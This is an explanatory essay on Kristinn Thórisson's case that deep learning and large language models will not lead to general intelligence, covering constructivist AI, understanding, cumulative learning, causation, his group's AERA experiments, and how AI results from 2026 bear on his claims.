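# Kristinn R. Thórisson's case that deep learning and large language models will not lead to AGI

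## Who is Thórisson, and what does he count as general intelligence?

Kristinn R. Thórisson is an Icelandic computer scientist who argues that deep learning, the technique behind ChatGPT and most other current artificial intelligence (AI), will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI, which Thórisson often calls general machine intelligence, means a machine that can learn and act across many kinds of tasks and situations, as people do. Deep learning means training many-layered artificial neural networks by adjusting numerical weights to reduce error on data. A large language model (LLM) is a deep network trained to predict text. Thórisson objects that such systems do not understand cause and effect, depend too heavily on their designers, and do not build up knowledge over a lifetime as people and animals do. This view grew out of his own attempts to build intelligent systems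 by hand, and much of it is older than LLMs.

### Career

Thórisson received his doctorate from MIT in 1996 for work on "communicative humanoids", computer characters that converse face to face. His character Gandalf, demonstrated that year, held real-time conversations using speech, gaze and gesture. Since 2004 he has taught at Reykjavik University, where he co-founded the AI laboratory CADIA. He is also the founding director of the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM), a non-profit research centre. He co-founded the web company Radar Networks and worked with Honda on software that let its humanoid robot ASIMO play board games with children. The AGI Society's *The 19th Annual AGI Conference* lists him as a keynote speaker at the society's 2025 meeting.

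Thórisson's publications on human-computer dialogue go back to the early 1990s, so he has worked on AI for more than three decades. General intelligence became his explicit goal only partway through that time. In the interview *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI* (Muehlhauser, 2014), he recalled spending close to two decades integrating hand-built components before his group began to ask what a system would need to cope on its own after leaving the laboratory.

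### How deep networks and language models learn

A deep network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function to the next layer. The weights start out random. In training, the network processes a batch of examples, and a loss function L measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out how a small change in each weight w would change the loss, and every weight moves a little in the direction that lowers it:

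w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The cycle repeats a very large number of times.

For an LLM, the examples are passages of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Developers usually train the model further on sample answers, on human ratings, and on problems in fields like mathematics and programming where software can check the result.

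Developers then normally freeze the weights and release the model. Whatever a user types goes into the context, the text the model processes as it produces each new token. Context can change a model's behaviour a great deal. For example, if a user explains the rules of an invented card game, the model may play it competently a moment later. But the weights haven't changed, and a new conversation starts without the rules. Some products save notes and add them to the context of later conversations, but this doesn't change the weights either. The difference between lasting weights and temporary context matters for what Thórisson means by learning.

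### Constructionist and constructivist AI

The first method Thórisson criticized was his own. In *Constructionist Design Methodology for Interactive Intelligences*, Thórisson, Benko and colleagues (2004) proposed building large interactive systems from modular blocks and reusing earlier work wherever possible. Five years later, in his keynote *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.*, Thórisson (2009) argued that no method of this kind would produce general intelligence. He compared the AI developer to a construction worker who puts a system together piece by piece.

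On his university web page, Thórisson defines constructionist AI as a system built by hand that learns only within situations and tasks specified by a programmer. A constructivist system starts from a small program, the seed, then directs its own growth, modifies its own architecture and learns to handle a wide range of new situations. The name "constructivist" refers to the psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children construct their own knowledge, though Thórisson told Muehlhauser that the link is abstract.

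The keynote drew on two systems from his research, the architecture for ASIMO and an artificial radio host that learned to avoid interruptions and awkward pauses when talking to people. His single-agent systems of this type sometimes had more than 80 modules, most only a few pages of code, and he counted the ASIMO and radio-host architectures among the finer-grained ones of their day. Although both systems worked, he saw limits that more effort would not remove.

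Thórisson's systems were limited in size because people had to write every module. Integration was a harder problem. Thórisson calls attention, analogy-making and learning "transversal functions", meaning that they have to operate across every part of a mind. But his modules could only exchange data in formats agreed beforehand, and some, such as commercial speech recognisers, could not be modified. Hand-written algorithms also governed the connections between modules, so a system could tune some components but could not reorganise itself as it learned. After a decade with his methodology, Thórisson judged its improvement over standard software practice to be "at best linear", while problems of interaction between modules grew exponentially with the size of the system.

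This came from a more general worry about dividing up the problem. Researchers had split intelligence into areas such as vision, speech and planning, hoping that someone would later combine the solutions. Thórisson argued that nobody can understand an ecosystem by studying one lake and three animal species, and that separately developed theories of mental functions may not fit together at all.

His alternative was software that writes and organises much of its own code. Thórisson (2012) developed the proposal at greater length in *A New Constructivist AI*. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023), a review of constructivist work, describes the central requirement as an architecture that grows automatically from seeds. One principle is that the system must represent time, including how long its own thinking takes, because a plan finished after the deadline is useless. Another is that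 its components must be small and transparent, because a system can only rewrite parts of itself that it can analyse. Thórisson and colleagues built AERA (Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture) along these lines.

Thórisson's 2009 argument applies only partly to deep learning. He presented its central claim, that general intelligence is too complex for traditional software methods, as an operating assumption, and he acknowledged that readers might find two systems a narrow basis for it. His evidence concerned the difficulty of adding hand-written modules. Deep networks largely avoid this problem because nobody writes their internal functions, and developers have found it far easier to add weights than he found it to add modules. The limit on size therefore does not carry over to LLMs. Their dependence on designers remains a problem, and it became the core of his complaint.

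He made that complaint in public at an AI festival in Reykjavik, in a talk listed under October 31, 2014 in his *Selected Publications & Presentations*. According to IIIM, which co-hosted the festival, he said that software at the time could not "figure stuff out for itself" and relied on its designers whenever its environment changed even slightly. IIIM also wrote in its summary that people code all the functions and knowledge of AI systems by hand. That was wrong about neural networks in 2014, since they learn their weights from data.

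In the interview with Muehlhauser, published the month before, Thórisson went further. He classed every existing approach as constructionist, including the "sub-symbolic" family to which neural networks belong, and called such methods "grossly insufficient" for general intelligence. Muehlhauser suggested that researchers might reach AGI by extending the most useful techniques of the day, such as deep learning. Thórisson answered that such work, without a guiding theory, is essentially a blind search. He compared the field's sense of steady progress to a cartoon in which cows practising the pole vault expect to be ready for the moon soon. He did allow for "whatever works", provided researchers have clear goals and check that their methods suit those goals.

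By 2017 he had argued against neural networks in particular. He objected that designers choose a network's task, fix its inputs in advance and switch off its learning before release, because its behaviour would otherwise change unpredictably. He also held that a network could learn only one task. LLMs have since refuted that, but freezing a network's weights before release remains normal practice. In Computer Weekly's report on a 2022 paper he wrote with Henry Minsky, he still described current AI as constructionist.

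### What a general intelligence must be able to do

In his 2009 keynote, Thórisson defined a generally intelligent system as one that can study and learn disparate tasks, facts and situations in environments about as complex as the real world. A machine that can learn to fix cars, do the dishes and cook dinner would qualify, which he called a fairly trivial example. So would one that can acquire the skills to invent things or negotiate peace treaties. This definition is close to common usage in the field. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the volume that contains Thórisson's 2012 chapter, Wang and Goertzel likewise treat intelligence as a general-purpose capability that extends to fundamentally new areas.

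His later work is more demanding, and asks what has to happen inside such a system.

### Understanding

In *About Understanding* (2016), Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues define understanding in terms of models. A phenomenon Φ can be a process, an event or a state of affairs. Relations, including causal ones, connect its elements to each other and to the rest of the world. An agent's models of Φ, written M_Φ, are information structures the agent can use to explain, predict and re-create Φ, and to make plans about it. The agent's understanding depends on how completely M_Φ represents the elements of Φ and how accurately it represents the relevant ones. Understanding comes in degrees and can be uneven, since an agent may know a phenomenon's internal workings well but know little about how it affects anything else.

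They propose four tests. An electric kettle will do as an example.

*Prediction* is the crudest. Someone who has often watched a kettle can predict that the water will boil a few minutes after the indicator light comes on. A correlation is enough for this. The switch turns on both the light and the heating element, so the light and the boiling go together even though the light does not heat the water.

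*Achieving goals* generally takes causal knowledge. A person who wants tea has to know that pressing the switch produces heat and that covering the indicator light will not stop the heating. The authors ask only for an effective plan, so that a lack of skill with particular controls does not count against the agent.

*Explanation* is stronger evidence, because people and machines sometimes reach a goal by a trick or by rote. Someone who can explain the kettle well would say that current heats the element, which heats the water, and that steam then reaches a metal strip, which bends and cuts the power. Someone who knows this can also work out why a kettle may keep boiling with its lid open.

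*Re-creation* is perhaps the strongest evidence of understanding. It means producing a kettle, or a model of one detailed enough to reproduce its essential features. Gaps in understanding tend to show up here. For example, a model that leaves out the metal strip will boil dry.

Each test yields a score between 0 and 1, and a thorough assessment uses all four. The authors give no formula for deriving the scores from completeness and accuracy, so the theory is more a framework for designing tests than a complete method of measurement.

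Thórisson and colleagues also hold that understanding consists in having good models, not in passing any of the tests, which only supply evidence of such models. This makes it hard to judge a system that does well on all four tests but whose internal workings nobody can read. They remark that the knowledge in artificial neural networks, unlike AERA's explicit models, cannot be mapped symbolically onto the subject it concerns. That is a reason to find networks opaque, but it does not establish that their models are wrong, since a network might represent causes accurately in a form that people cannot easily read.

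The theory does not rule out machine understanding. The authors regard John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment meant to show that manipulating symbols is not understanding, as long refuted. They do insist that an AGI must be able to deepen its understanding by itself. They also hold that an event means something to an agent through its implications for the agent's own goals. News that an airport gate has closed, for example, means one thing to a traveller already on the plane and another to one still in the terminal.

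### Cumulative learning

*Cumulative Learning* (2019), which Thórisson wrote with Jordi Bieger, Xiang Li and Pei Wang, describes the kind of learning an agent needs to deepen its understanding over time. The learner keeps a single, unified body of knowledge and continually works new information from many contexts into it. It takes in all new information this way by default, whether or not the information agrees with what it already believes. Wang's reasoning system, NARS, and AERA serve as examples of partial progress.

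The definition has 15 dimensions in three groups, and a system can do well on some and badly on others. The first group concerns memory. A learner must store what is relevant, recall it when a task needs it, compress it, merge new knowledge with old, replace worse knowledge with better, and, because memory and computing time are finite, discard what it needs least.

The learner must be plastic enough to take in new knowledge and stable enough to avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task wipes out critical knowledge of an earlier one. Neural networks are prone to this because training on the new task changes the same weights that supported the old one. Engineers can freeze some of the knowledge, or keep the old data and retrain on it along with the new, but Thórisson and colleagues object that these workarounds run into limits of space and time as tasks accumulate.

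The second group is about timing: how many things a system can learn at once or in succession, and how soon it can accept new information and merge it with the rest. At one extreme, a system trains on a complete, fixed set of data and afterwards only applies the result. The authors place artificial neural networks at this end. At the other, the learner updates its model m after each new observation d, using nothing else:

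m_new = f(m, d)

An ideal cumulative learner is always learning, with no separate training phase, and nobody tells it where one task ends and the next begins. Thórisson and his co-authors ask whether playing tennis against Roger Federer is a different task from playing against Rafael Nadal or a child, or from playing squash. In the real world, a learner has to work out for itself which of its earlier knowledge applies.

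The third group concerns generality. The learner should accept many kinds of data, carry knowledge from one purpose to another, and use what it knows to learn better. New information should also improve existing knowledge, even when the two are only distantly related. For AGI, the authors want all of these abilities in one system, and they doubt that engineers can achieve this by joining separate mechanisms built on incompatible theories, which repeats the 2009 complaint about modules.

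Together, the 2016 and 2019 definitions set a standard for how a system works and learns as well as for what it can do. Suppose a robot with frozen weights could repair cars, wash dishes and cook dinner on the day it left the factory. It would fall short of Thórisson's standard if it relied on correlations where it needed causes, or if it learned nothing lasting from a year in the same kitchen, even though many people would call it generally intelligent.

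## What does he say deep learning and LLMs lack?

Thórisson argues that deep learning will not lead to AGI because it cannot provide certain abilities that general intelligence requires. In *The Future of AI Research* (2022), he and Henry Minsky, co-founder and chief technology officer of Leela AI, argue that a general intelligence must unify causal relations, reasoning and cognitive development. They say a single architecture must represent causes, manage its own growing knowledge and generate its own meaning. They regard these components as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

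The paper's subtitle is "Ten Defeasible 'Axioms of Intelligence'". People normally accept an axiom without proof and don't revise it, so "defeasible axiom" is close to a contradiction, which may be why "axioms" is in quotation marks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* calls reasoning defeasible when the argument is rationally compelling but not deductively valid, so that further information may defeat it. For example, someone who sees a neighbour's car in the drive can reasonably conclude that she is at home, but should drop the conclusion on hearing that she left by train. In *IWSSL*, his introduction to the workshop volume that contains the paper, Thórisson (2022) called the axioms ten "disprovable claims" meant to push young researchers beyond contemporary AI.

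The topics he listed there as out of reach for contemporary methods include cumulative learning, general-purpose control and existential autonomy, which means operating in a complex, changing environment without help from the designers and with little advance information about that environment. He also grouped deep networks with the expert systems of the 1970s because, in his view, people define the key rules and concepts of both by hand. That description fits LLMs poorly, since they learn their concepts from text.

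Computer Weekly's *Icelandic researcher advocates for an overhaul of artificial intelligence* gives some of the paper's requirements in more detail. When an AI encounters something new, it should form hypotheses about its causes and keep track of the arguments for and against each one. It should also represent what it does not know when it makes a plan. Thórisson told the magazine that the most important ingredients are handling novelty, managing experience autonomously and representing cause and effect. He thought constructivist methods already offered a starting point for the first two, but said researchers still had a long way to go before any system could model cause and effect well by itself.

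### Cause and correlation

In the same interview, Thórisson said that deep networks rely only on statistical representations. He argued that they therefore cannot reliably separate spurious correlations from causal ones, even when their training data includes causal information. "As a result," he said, "they cannot tell you when they are making things up."

Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award and developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, shares the first part of this complaint. He told Axios in *AI pioneer proposes new roadmap to intelligent machines* that machine learning relies on correlation and association, which he considers elementary forms of thinking.

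A barometer shows what is at stake. Suppose that air pressure is low on 20% of days. Storms follow on 90% of those days and on 5% of the others, and the barometer's needle tracks the pressure perfectly. The overall chance of a storm is then

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22

Anyone who sees a low needle should expect a storm with a probability of 90%. But suppose someone pushes the needle down by hand, on a day chosen without regard to the weather. The air pressure has not changed, so the chance of a storm is the ordinary 22%. In Pearl's notation, where "do" marks an intervention:

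P(storm | needle low) = 0.90

P(storm | do(needle low)) = 0.22

A network trained on years of needle readings and storms will learn the 0.90. To arrive at the 0.22, it would also need information about why low needles and storms occur together, which the records do not contain. A world where the needle caused storms could produce exactly the same records, but there, pushing the needle down would bring a storm 90% of the time. More data of the same kind will never show which of the two worlds the records came from.

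But this limit comes from the records, so it applies to every learner. Thórisson's own system, AERA, would do no better with them than a neural network, and neither would a person who had only those two columns of figures and no other knowledge of weather. Recording more variables helps only up to a point. If the barometer sometimes stuck, a separate record of air pressure would show that storms follow the pressure regardless of the needle's position. That would rule out a direct effect of the needle on storms, but not the possibility that the needle changes the pressure.

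Thórisson accepts correlations as a starting point but objects that networks stop there. In a 2020 paper on his publications page, he proposed that learning should start from observed correlations and analogy but be organised around causal relations. In *The ‘Explanation Hypothesis’ in General Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), he added that a cause cannot come after its effect, so a method that keeps only the statistics and ignores direction discards information an agent needs to get things done. This criticism applies to a simple correlation, which is the same in both directions. It applies less clearly to networks, which can learn from sequences what tends to follow what. Order in time does not establish causation anyway, since a barometer's needle falls before a storm arrives but does not cause it.

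Unlike the barometer records, an LLM's training text includes descriptions of what people changed and what happened next, in laboratory reports, repair manuals and accounts of medical trials. It also includes direct statements that barometers do not cause storms. A model can learn the right answer from such text without doing an experiment. People acquire much of their causal knowledge in the same way, and most people who know that smoking causes lung cancer have never run a study of it.

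Thórisson's remark about data that "includes causal information" suggests that he had this reply in mind, but he gave the magazine no argument against it. He could argue that a model may have learned the sentence about barometers without learning the structure behind it, and would then fail with an unfamiliar device that works the same way. Causal knowledge seems to matter for this kind of transfer. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, write that researchers think causal cognition underlies people's ability to generalise and to learn efficiently in new domains, where they consider current machine learning weak. Experiments are needed to find out whether LLMs transfer what they have read about causes.

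Deep networks can also learn actively, as in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the consequences of its own actions. An LLM agent that changes one line of a program and runs it again is performing an experiment. If an agent pushed a barometer needle down on 100 randomly chosen days, it would count about 22 storms if air pressure caused both the needle's movements and the storms, and about 90 if the needle controlled the weather.

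*Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (Bishop, 2020) describes a 2019 DeepMind project that used reinforcement learning to train a network to solve a range of problems with causal structure. Bishop doubted that systems with causal reasoning would genuinely understand anything or transfer knowledge smoothly from one domain to another. That doubt counts against Thórisson's remedy at least as much as against deep learning. Thórisson's argument from statistics is strong against a network that learns only from passive records, but much weaker against one that learns from descriptions of experiments or carries them out.

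The link between confusing correlations with causes and not knowing when one is making things up is also less direct than he suggests. A forecaster who has no idea how a barometer works can announce a 90% chance of a storm whenever the reading is low, and be exactly right about the uncertainty because storms follow on nine of every ten such days. But if somebody pushes the needle down, the forecaster will still announce 90% when the true figure is 22%, and nothing in past experience will warn of the error.

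A lack of causal knowledge can make a system confidently wrong when circumstances change. But when an LLM invents a book title, the usual problem is that it lacks a fact and produces something plausible instead, which could happen even if it had a perfect causal model of the book's subject.

### Learning after release

An agent also has to remember what it finds out by experiment, and Thórisson's second complaint is that neural networks cannot do this in the way general intelligence requires. In his 2021 paper, he wrote that no artificial neural network yet learned cumulatively, and he again pointed to the practice of switching off learning after training. A network with frozen weights never has to revise one specific piece of its knowledge while in use, and he thinks its design prevents it from doing so.

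Developers can retrain a network and release a new version, but then people decide when it learns and what it learns from. Thórisson requires a learner to merge new information with old frequently relative to its lifetime. A model that stays fixed from its release until its replacement doesn't do this, however quickly its developers replace it.

The context window does not make up for this lack. An LLM can immediately use a discovery held there, but space is limited, the discovery is lost when the conversation ends, and the model never merges it with the knowledge in its weights.

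Critics can reply that the learner is the whole system, including whatever stores its discoveries. The agent with the barometer could write its finding in a file, and a search program could add the note to the context whenever barometers came up. *Machine reasoning framework for Large Language Models*, a review of methods for improving LLM reasoning, lists such memory-augmented designs among the key approaches. The 2019 definition of cumulative learning doesn't require a system to keep its knowledge in weights. A system can also inspect and correct one written note without disturbing the others, a property Thórisson finds missing in networks.

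Storing notes is easier than connecting and reconciling them. A cumulative learner should see, without a designer having planned for it, that its note about the barometer also applies to a fuel gauge, because pushing the gauge's needle to "full" does not fill the tank. It also has to reconcile notes that contradict each other or contradict what the weights contain. LLMs can do some of this by rereading and rewriting their notes, and there is no obvious reason why they could not, in principle, do it well. It is less clear how reliable they are after years of accumulated notes.

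Some skills are also difficult to write down. A robot will not become good at cracking eggs by reading a note about how hard to squeeze. Learning such skills probably takes continual training, in which the weights keep changing while the system is in use, and this brings back the danger of catastrophic forgetting. Thórisson mentioned research arguing that the design of neural networks makes them incapable of cumulative learning, but he did not go that far. In 2021 he allowed that some future version might manage it after additions and significant modifications of the kind he proposed. That leaves open whether the result would still count as deep learning.

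### Must a general learner explain things to itself?

Those modifications come from his explanation hypothesis, which is that generating explanations is a fundamental and necessary process in general self-supervised learning. The explanations are internal, and the learner need not be able to tell them to anyone. Thórisson uses "self-supervised" to mean that the learner has no teacher of any kind and no other outside aid tailored to its progress. This is stricter than the usual machine-learning sense, in which the training targets come from the data itself, as when a model is trained to predict the next token of a text.

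Thórisson's argument starts from the size of the world. An agent can observe only a few things at a time and remember only a fraction of them, so its knowledge arrives in pieces, and some of the pieces will be wrong. When it meets something new, it has to form hypotheses about its parts and how they are related. Earlier knowledge helps, but nobody can work out beforehand which knowledge will be relevant, because that depends on what the agent is observing and trying to do, so the agent has to judge relevance on the spot. Thórisson considers this a case of abduction, reasoning from observations to a hypothesis that would explain them.

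The agent's hypotheses will often conflict, and its learning succeeds only if these conflicts decrease over time, on average. To reduce them, the agent has to weigh the evidence for and against each hypothesis. Thórisson calls a coherent set of arguments from this evidence an explanation. The smallest case he describes has two hypotheses with something in common and one piece of evidence that favours one over the other.

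Thórisson infers that a general learner must be able to reason, represent causes, inspect its own knowledge and build large models out of small ones, because it has to judge between competing causal explanations. For example, someone new to barometers might wonder whether a falling needle causes storms or whether something unseen causes both. Suppose a child then knocks the needle down and no storm follows. On the earlier figures, the probability of a day without a storm is 78% if the needle does nothing and 10% if it causes storms, so this observation favours the unseen cause by almost eight to one.

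Thórisson argues that any process that selects a piece of knowledge, compares it with alternatives in the light of evidence and revises it does what reasoning does, however it works inside. This is his reply to the objection that some learner might get by without reasoning. He extends the argument to animals. He holds that a rabbit that finds a safe path through a forest must have explanatory processes, even though it cannot explain its route to anybody and may have no access to those processes. He suggests that they consist of small, mixed steps of deduction, induction, abduction and analogy, which he calls micro-ampliative reasoning.

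This reply protects the hypothesis but makes it harder to rule out neural networks. If a rabbit's brain can generate explanations in the required sense, then explanations need not consist of sentences or explicit symbols, and a trained network might generate them too. Thórisson answers that networks lack the localised pieces of knowledge that explanations must work on. But nobody can identify individual hypotheses in a rabbit's neurons either, so the difficulty of finding such pieces in a network is weak evidence that they are absent.

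Thórisson wrote in 2021 that nobody knew how, or whether, neural networks could acquire a reasoning mechanism of this kind. LLMs can now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps may include rival hypotheses with evidence for each. The written hypotheses are separate, and the model can revise any of them.

Thórisson makes a good case that a general learner has to revise parts of its knowledge without damaging the rest. He would need a separate argument to show that those parts must be explicit models like AERA's. *Cumulative Learning With Causal Relational Models (2018)*, which Thórisson wrote with Talbot, describes a mechanism that builds such models, uses them to predict events and achieve goals, and can run throughout an agent's lifetime. He and his colleagues have implemented these methods, but a working system can show only that one design is possible, not that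 every other design will fail. Thórisson presented the explanation hypothesis as open and called for research into its empirical foundations.

### Meaning and autonomy

In *A Theory of Foundational Meaning Generation in Autonomous Systems, Natural & Artificial* (2024), Thórisson and Gregorio Talevi also give causal models a role in meaning. They say an agent generates meaning in the present moment, using reliable causal models that bring together its goals, predictions, plans, knowledge and current situation. For example, a falling barometer means that a sailor about to leave harbour should stay, because she can work out what a storm would do to her boat. They argue that "autonomy without meaning is impossible" and that generating meaning without autonomy is meaningless.

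Much of the claim that autonomy requires meaning follows from defining meaning as an event's implications for an agent's goals and plans. An agent that cannot work out those implications for itself cannot adjust its plans to unexpected events without help, and few people would call it autonomous. The substantial claim is that the agent must work out the implications from explicit representations of causes. This raises the same question as the explanation hypothesis, since Thórisson and Talevi intend their theory to cover natural agents as well as artificial ones.

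The claim that meaning requires autonomy depends on when a goal counts as the agent's own. In *Machines with Autonomy & General Intelligence*, Thórisson (2017) assumed that a machine's top-level goals would come from its designer, much as evolution gave living things their drives to survive and reproduce. In the 2021 paper, he counted keeping a constant speed as the goal of a car's cruise control. An LLM's goals might therefore count as its own too, which would weaken the argument that its storm warning to the sailor generates no meaning because only she has anything at stake.

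By that standard, an LLM agent told to bring a ship safely into port also has a goal. It can also set subgoals and abandon them when the forecast changes. Thórisson could still object that the goal lasts only as long as the task, and that the agent learned most of what it knows about storms from other people's writing. Developers could remove the first difference by giving an agent a standing goal and a lasting memory. The second matters only if secondhand knowledge is a worse guide to action, which Thórisson would have to show separately.

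## Do experiments and the AI systems of 2026 bear him out?

Thórisson's group has tested other people's learning methods and demonstrated its own. Most of this work predates today's LLMs, so it has to be compared with what AI systems can do now.

### Pole balancing

In *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format* (2021), Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues tested how five learning programs cope when a task they have mastered suddenly changes. Each program had to keep a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. A trial ended when the pole tilted more than 12 degrees or the cart moved more than 2.4 metres from the centre. A program had mastered the task once 100 consecutive trials lasted an average of 195 time steps (3.9 seconds).

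The programs first trained with normal controls (phase A). The researchers then swapped the controls, so that the command for "left" pushed the cart to the right (phase B), and later swapped them back. A program that has kept its old knowledge should do well as soon as phase A returns.

Four of the programs used reinforcement learning. One, a Q-learner, kept a table of values for 2,592 combinations of angle, position and speed. The other three were a double deep Q-network (DDQN), a policy-gradient learner and an actor-critic learner. The fifth program, OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), is a reasoning system based on Wang's NARS.

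All five did much worse when the controls changed. The paper plots the results as curves and gives no table of scores. According to its abstract, most programs never regained their original level in phase B, and they did even worse when the old controls came back. Only ONA performed about as well in the final phase as in the first. The paper's discussion adds, though, that the Q-learner and the DDQN reached the mastery criterion faster after every swap, which Eberding and colleagues attribute to their continued exploration. The actor-critic learner showed the clearest forgetting. The longer it trained in phase B, from 250 trials up to 1,000, the worse it did afterwards in phase A.

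Some of this forgetting was unavoidable. A program that receives only the current angle, position and speeds cannot be right in both phases, because the same situation requires opposite pushes. It has to overwrite one habit with the other unless it also receives a signal for the phase. When the researchers added that signal, the DDQN, the actor-critic learner and ONA all improved. The other two failed to reach the criterion, possibly because nobody had adjusted their settings for the new condition. The researchers did not include AERA. The paper explains how AERA should cope, by setting aside trusted models that suddenly fail and reloading them when the old situation returns, but leaves the test for later.

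The study provides little evidence about today's models because its programs learned a single task from scratch and could adapt only by further training. An LLM agent could detect from its context that the cart was going the wrong way and reverse its pushes without changing its weights, so it would have nothing to unlearn when the controls went back to normal. The results do support Thórisson's warning that further training can damage a network's old skills.

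### AERA's television interview

AERA is the group's main evidence that another approach works. Its knowledge consists of many small models. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* describes each model as a pattern for a cause, a pattern for its effect, and equations called guards. AERA runs its models forwards to predict events and backwards to find ways of achieving a goal. When a prediction fails or a goal is achieved unexpectedly, it writes new models of what it has just observed. These start with low reliability and gain influence only if later events match them.

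In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) tested an AERA agent called S1 on a mock television interview. Two people talked as animated figures in a virtual room while sensors tracked their head and arm movements. S1 watched them and then took over either role.

In the first experiment, the interviewer asked the interviewee to move coloured blocks. S1 watched for about two and a half minutes, or 17 turns of dialogue. In the second, they discussed the recycling of cans, bottles and other objects, using a vocabulary of 100 words, and S1 watched for about 20 hours, or 8,000 turns. The researchers then recorded S1 in conversation with one of the same people and found no mistakes in either experiment. S1 also handled a situation it had not seen. It had watched the interviewer interrupt near the end of an interview as time ran out. When a person playing the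 interviewee deliberately gave long answers to the first questions, S1 predicted that the interview would overrun and interrupted.

Computer Weekly reported that S1 started with two pages of seed code, ran on a regular desktop computer and wrote more than 100 pages of code for itself. The article said S1 did this "without learning anything beforehand", which is true but leaves out how much the seed supplied. S1 began with commands for moving its hand, grabbing, releasing and pointing, along with models of what moving and grabbing do. It also had categories for what it saw and heard, and goals such as pleasing the interviewer, which the designers defined as hearing "thank you" or a new question. A commercial speech recogniser turned sound into text, and a filter removed every word outside a set of 100. S1 received no grammar, so it had to learn word order, the timing of gestures and which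 answers fit which questions.

S1's performance is good evidence that a system built from explicit models can learn a complicated but narrow skill from little data. An LLM trains on vastly more text than S1 heard in 20 hours, but the comparison is uneven because the LLM can then talk about almost anything, while S1 could talk only about recycling.

The two experiments also raise doubt about how well S1's learning scales. S1 needed 480 times as much observation time for the recycling interview as for the blocks, which Nivel and colleagues attribute to the far greater number of ways the words could combine. Their results don't show how long a vocabulary of 10,000 words would take. In a footnote to *Autonomous Acquisition of Natural Language*, a 2014 conference paper on the same experiments, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues add that the people S1 observed always matched questions and answers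 correctly, and that incorrect language would have pushed the time well above 20 hours. Both people were developers of the system.

It is less clear that S1 learned causes. The 2013 report says that S1 identified the *correlation* between pointing and the word "there". The 2014 paper calls it a *causal relationship*. But people point and say "there" because they want to indicate a place, and neither act causes the other. The 2014 paper also concedes that AERA had difficulty with hidden causes, since it learned only from surprises in what it could observe directly. The air pressure behind a barometer's reading is one such cause.

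In 2014 Thórisson told Muehlhauser that the group's results went "far beyond state of the art in machine learning". AERA has developed since then, but the published demonstrations remain small. In *Autonomous Causal Generalization*, a doctoral thesis that Thórisson supervised, Sheikhlar (2025) gave AERA a way to reason by analogy and tested it on a simulated robot hand. AERA first learned to pick up a small cube with one grip and a large cube with another. When it was then given two spheres and a cylinder, it dropped the condition that objects must be cubes, kept the condition about size, and chose the right grip each time.

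In a second task, analogy led AERA to make a mistake. It had learned to turn the hand before grasping one block and to grasp a sphere directly. A new block resembled the sphere in colour and size, so AERA tried to grasp it directly and failed. It then recorded that a direct grasp fails when the hand is not aligned with a rectangular object, switched to its other plan, and did not repeat the mistake with the next block. The failure added one condition and left the rest of the system's knowledge unchanged, which is the sort of local correction Thórisson wants. But the experimenters had guided the hand through its first grasps, and AERA received properties such as "large" and "cube" as ready-made symbols. The examiners wrote that more complex and diverse examples would have strengthened the thesis, and Sheikhlar left larger problems and physical robots to future work.

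The project website's *Welcome to AERA* page describes the system as still under development and claims that its agents "excel at handling novelty". OpenAERA's *Publications* notes that most of the papers listed come from Reykjavik University and IIIM. The original interview team included researchers from Switzerland, Italy and Spain, but the list contains no replication of the experiment by an outside group. AERA shows that some of what Thórisson asks for is possible on a small scale, but not yet that his approach leads to general intelligence or does better than deep learning on any task on which both have been tested.

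### New situations

Deep-learning systems have improved a great deal at tasks they have not seen before. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning by placing a system in unfamiliar, game-like environments where it must work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve every environment while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

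This result counts against Thórisson's claim that current methods cannot handle novelty. In March he could have cited the test in his favour. The result still fits his complaint about designers in two ways. Scores rose from under 1% because people trained new models, not because one model went on learning. The adapted setup also added almost 30 percentage points, so a good part of the perfect score depended on help from outside the model.

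Thórisson could also reply that performance is not understanding, but his own tests of understanding include achieving goals. Someone who works out how to win an unfamiliar game has probably learned what the controls do. It would be odd to accept this inference for people and AERA but not for a neural network, unless there is some sign that the network succeeded by a trick.

### Mathematical discovery

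In his 2009 keynote, Thórisson counted a machine as generally intelligent if it could acquire the skills to invent things. Mathematics is a hard test of whether deep learning can produce something new, because a system cannot copy a proof of an open problem from existing text.

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, discussed them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a two-by-two table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are

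determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

The determinant remains fairly easy to compute for larger tables, but the proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

The reply about performance and understanding is weak here. A proof is an explanation of why a statement is true, and explanation is one of Thórisson's four tests. Blind search could in principle produce a correct proof, but the number of possible arguments grows so quickly with their length that this is hardly a realistic account of a result experts had failed to find for more than four decades.

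A better reply for him is that mathematics has fixed rules, and a program like Lean can immediately check whether an attempt has worked. VP ≠ VNP also involves no cause and effect, and the system can work on it without time pressure. The proofs are therefore strong evidence against the idea that deep learning cannot reason its way to new knowledge, but they don't bear on his claims about causation or about learning in a changing world.

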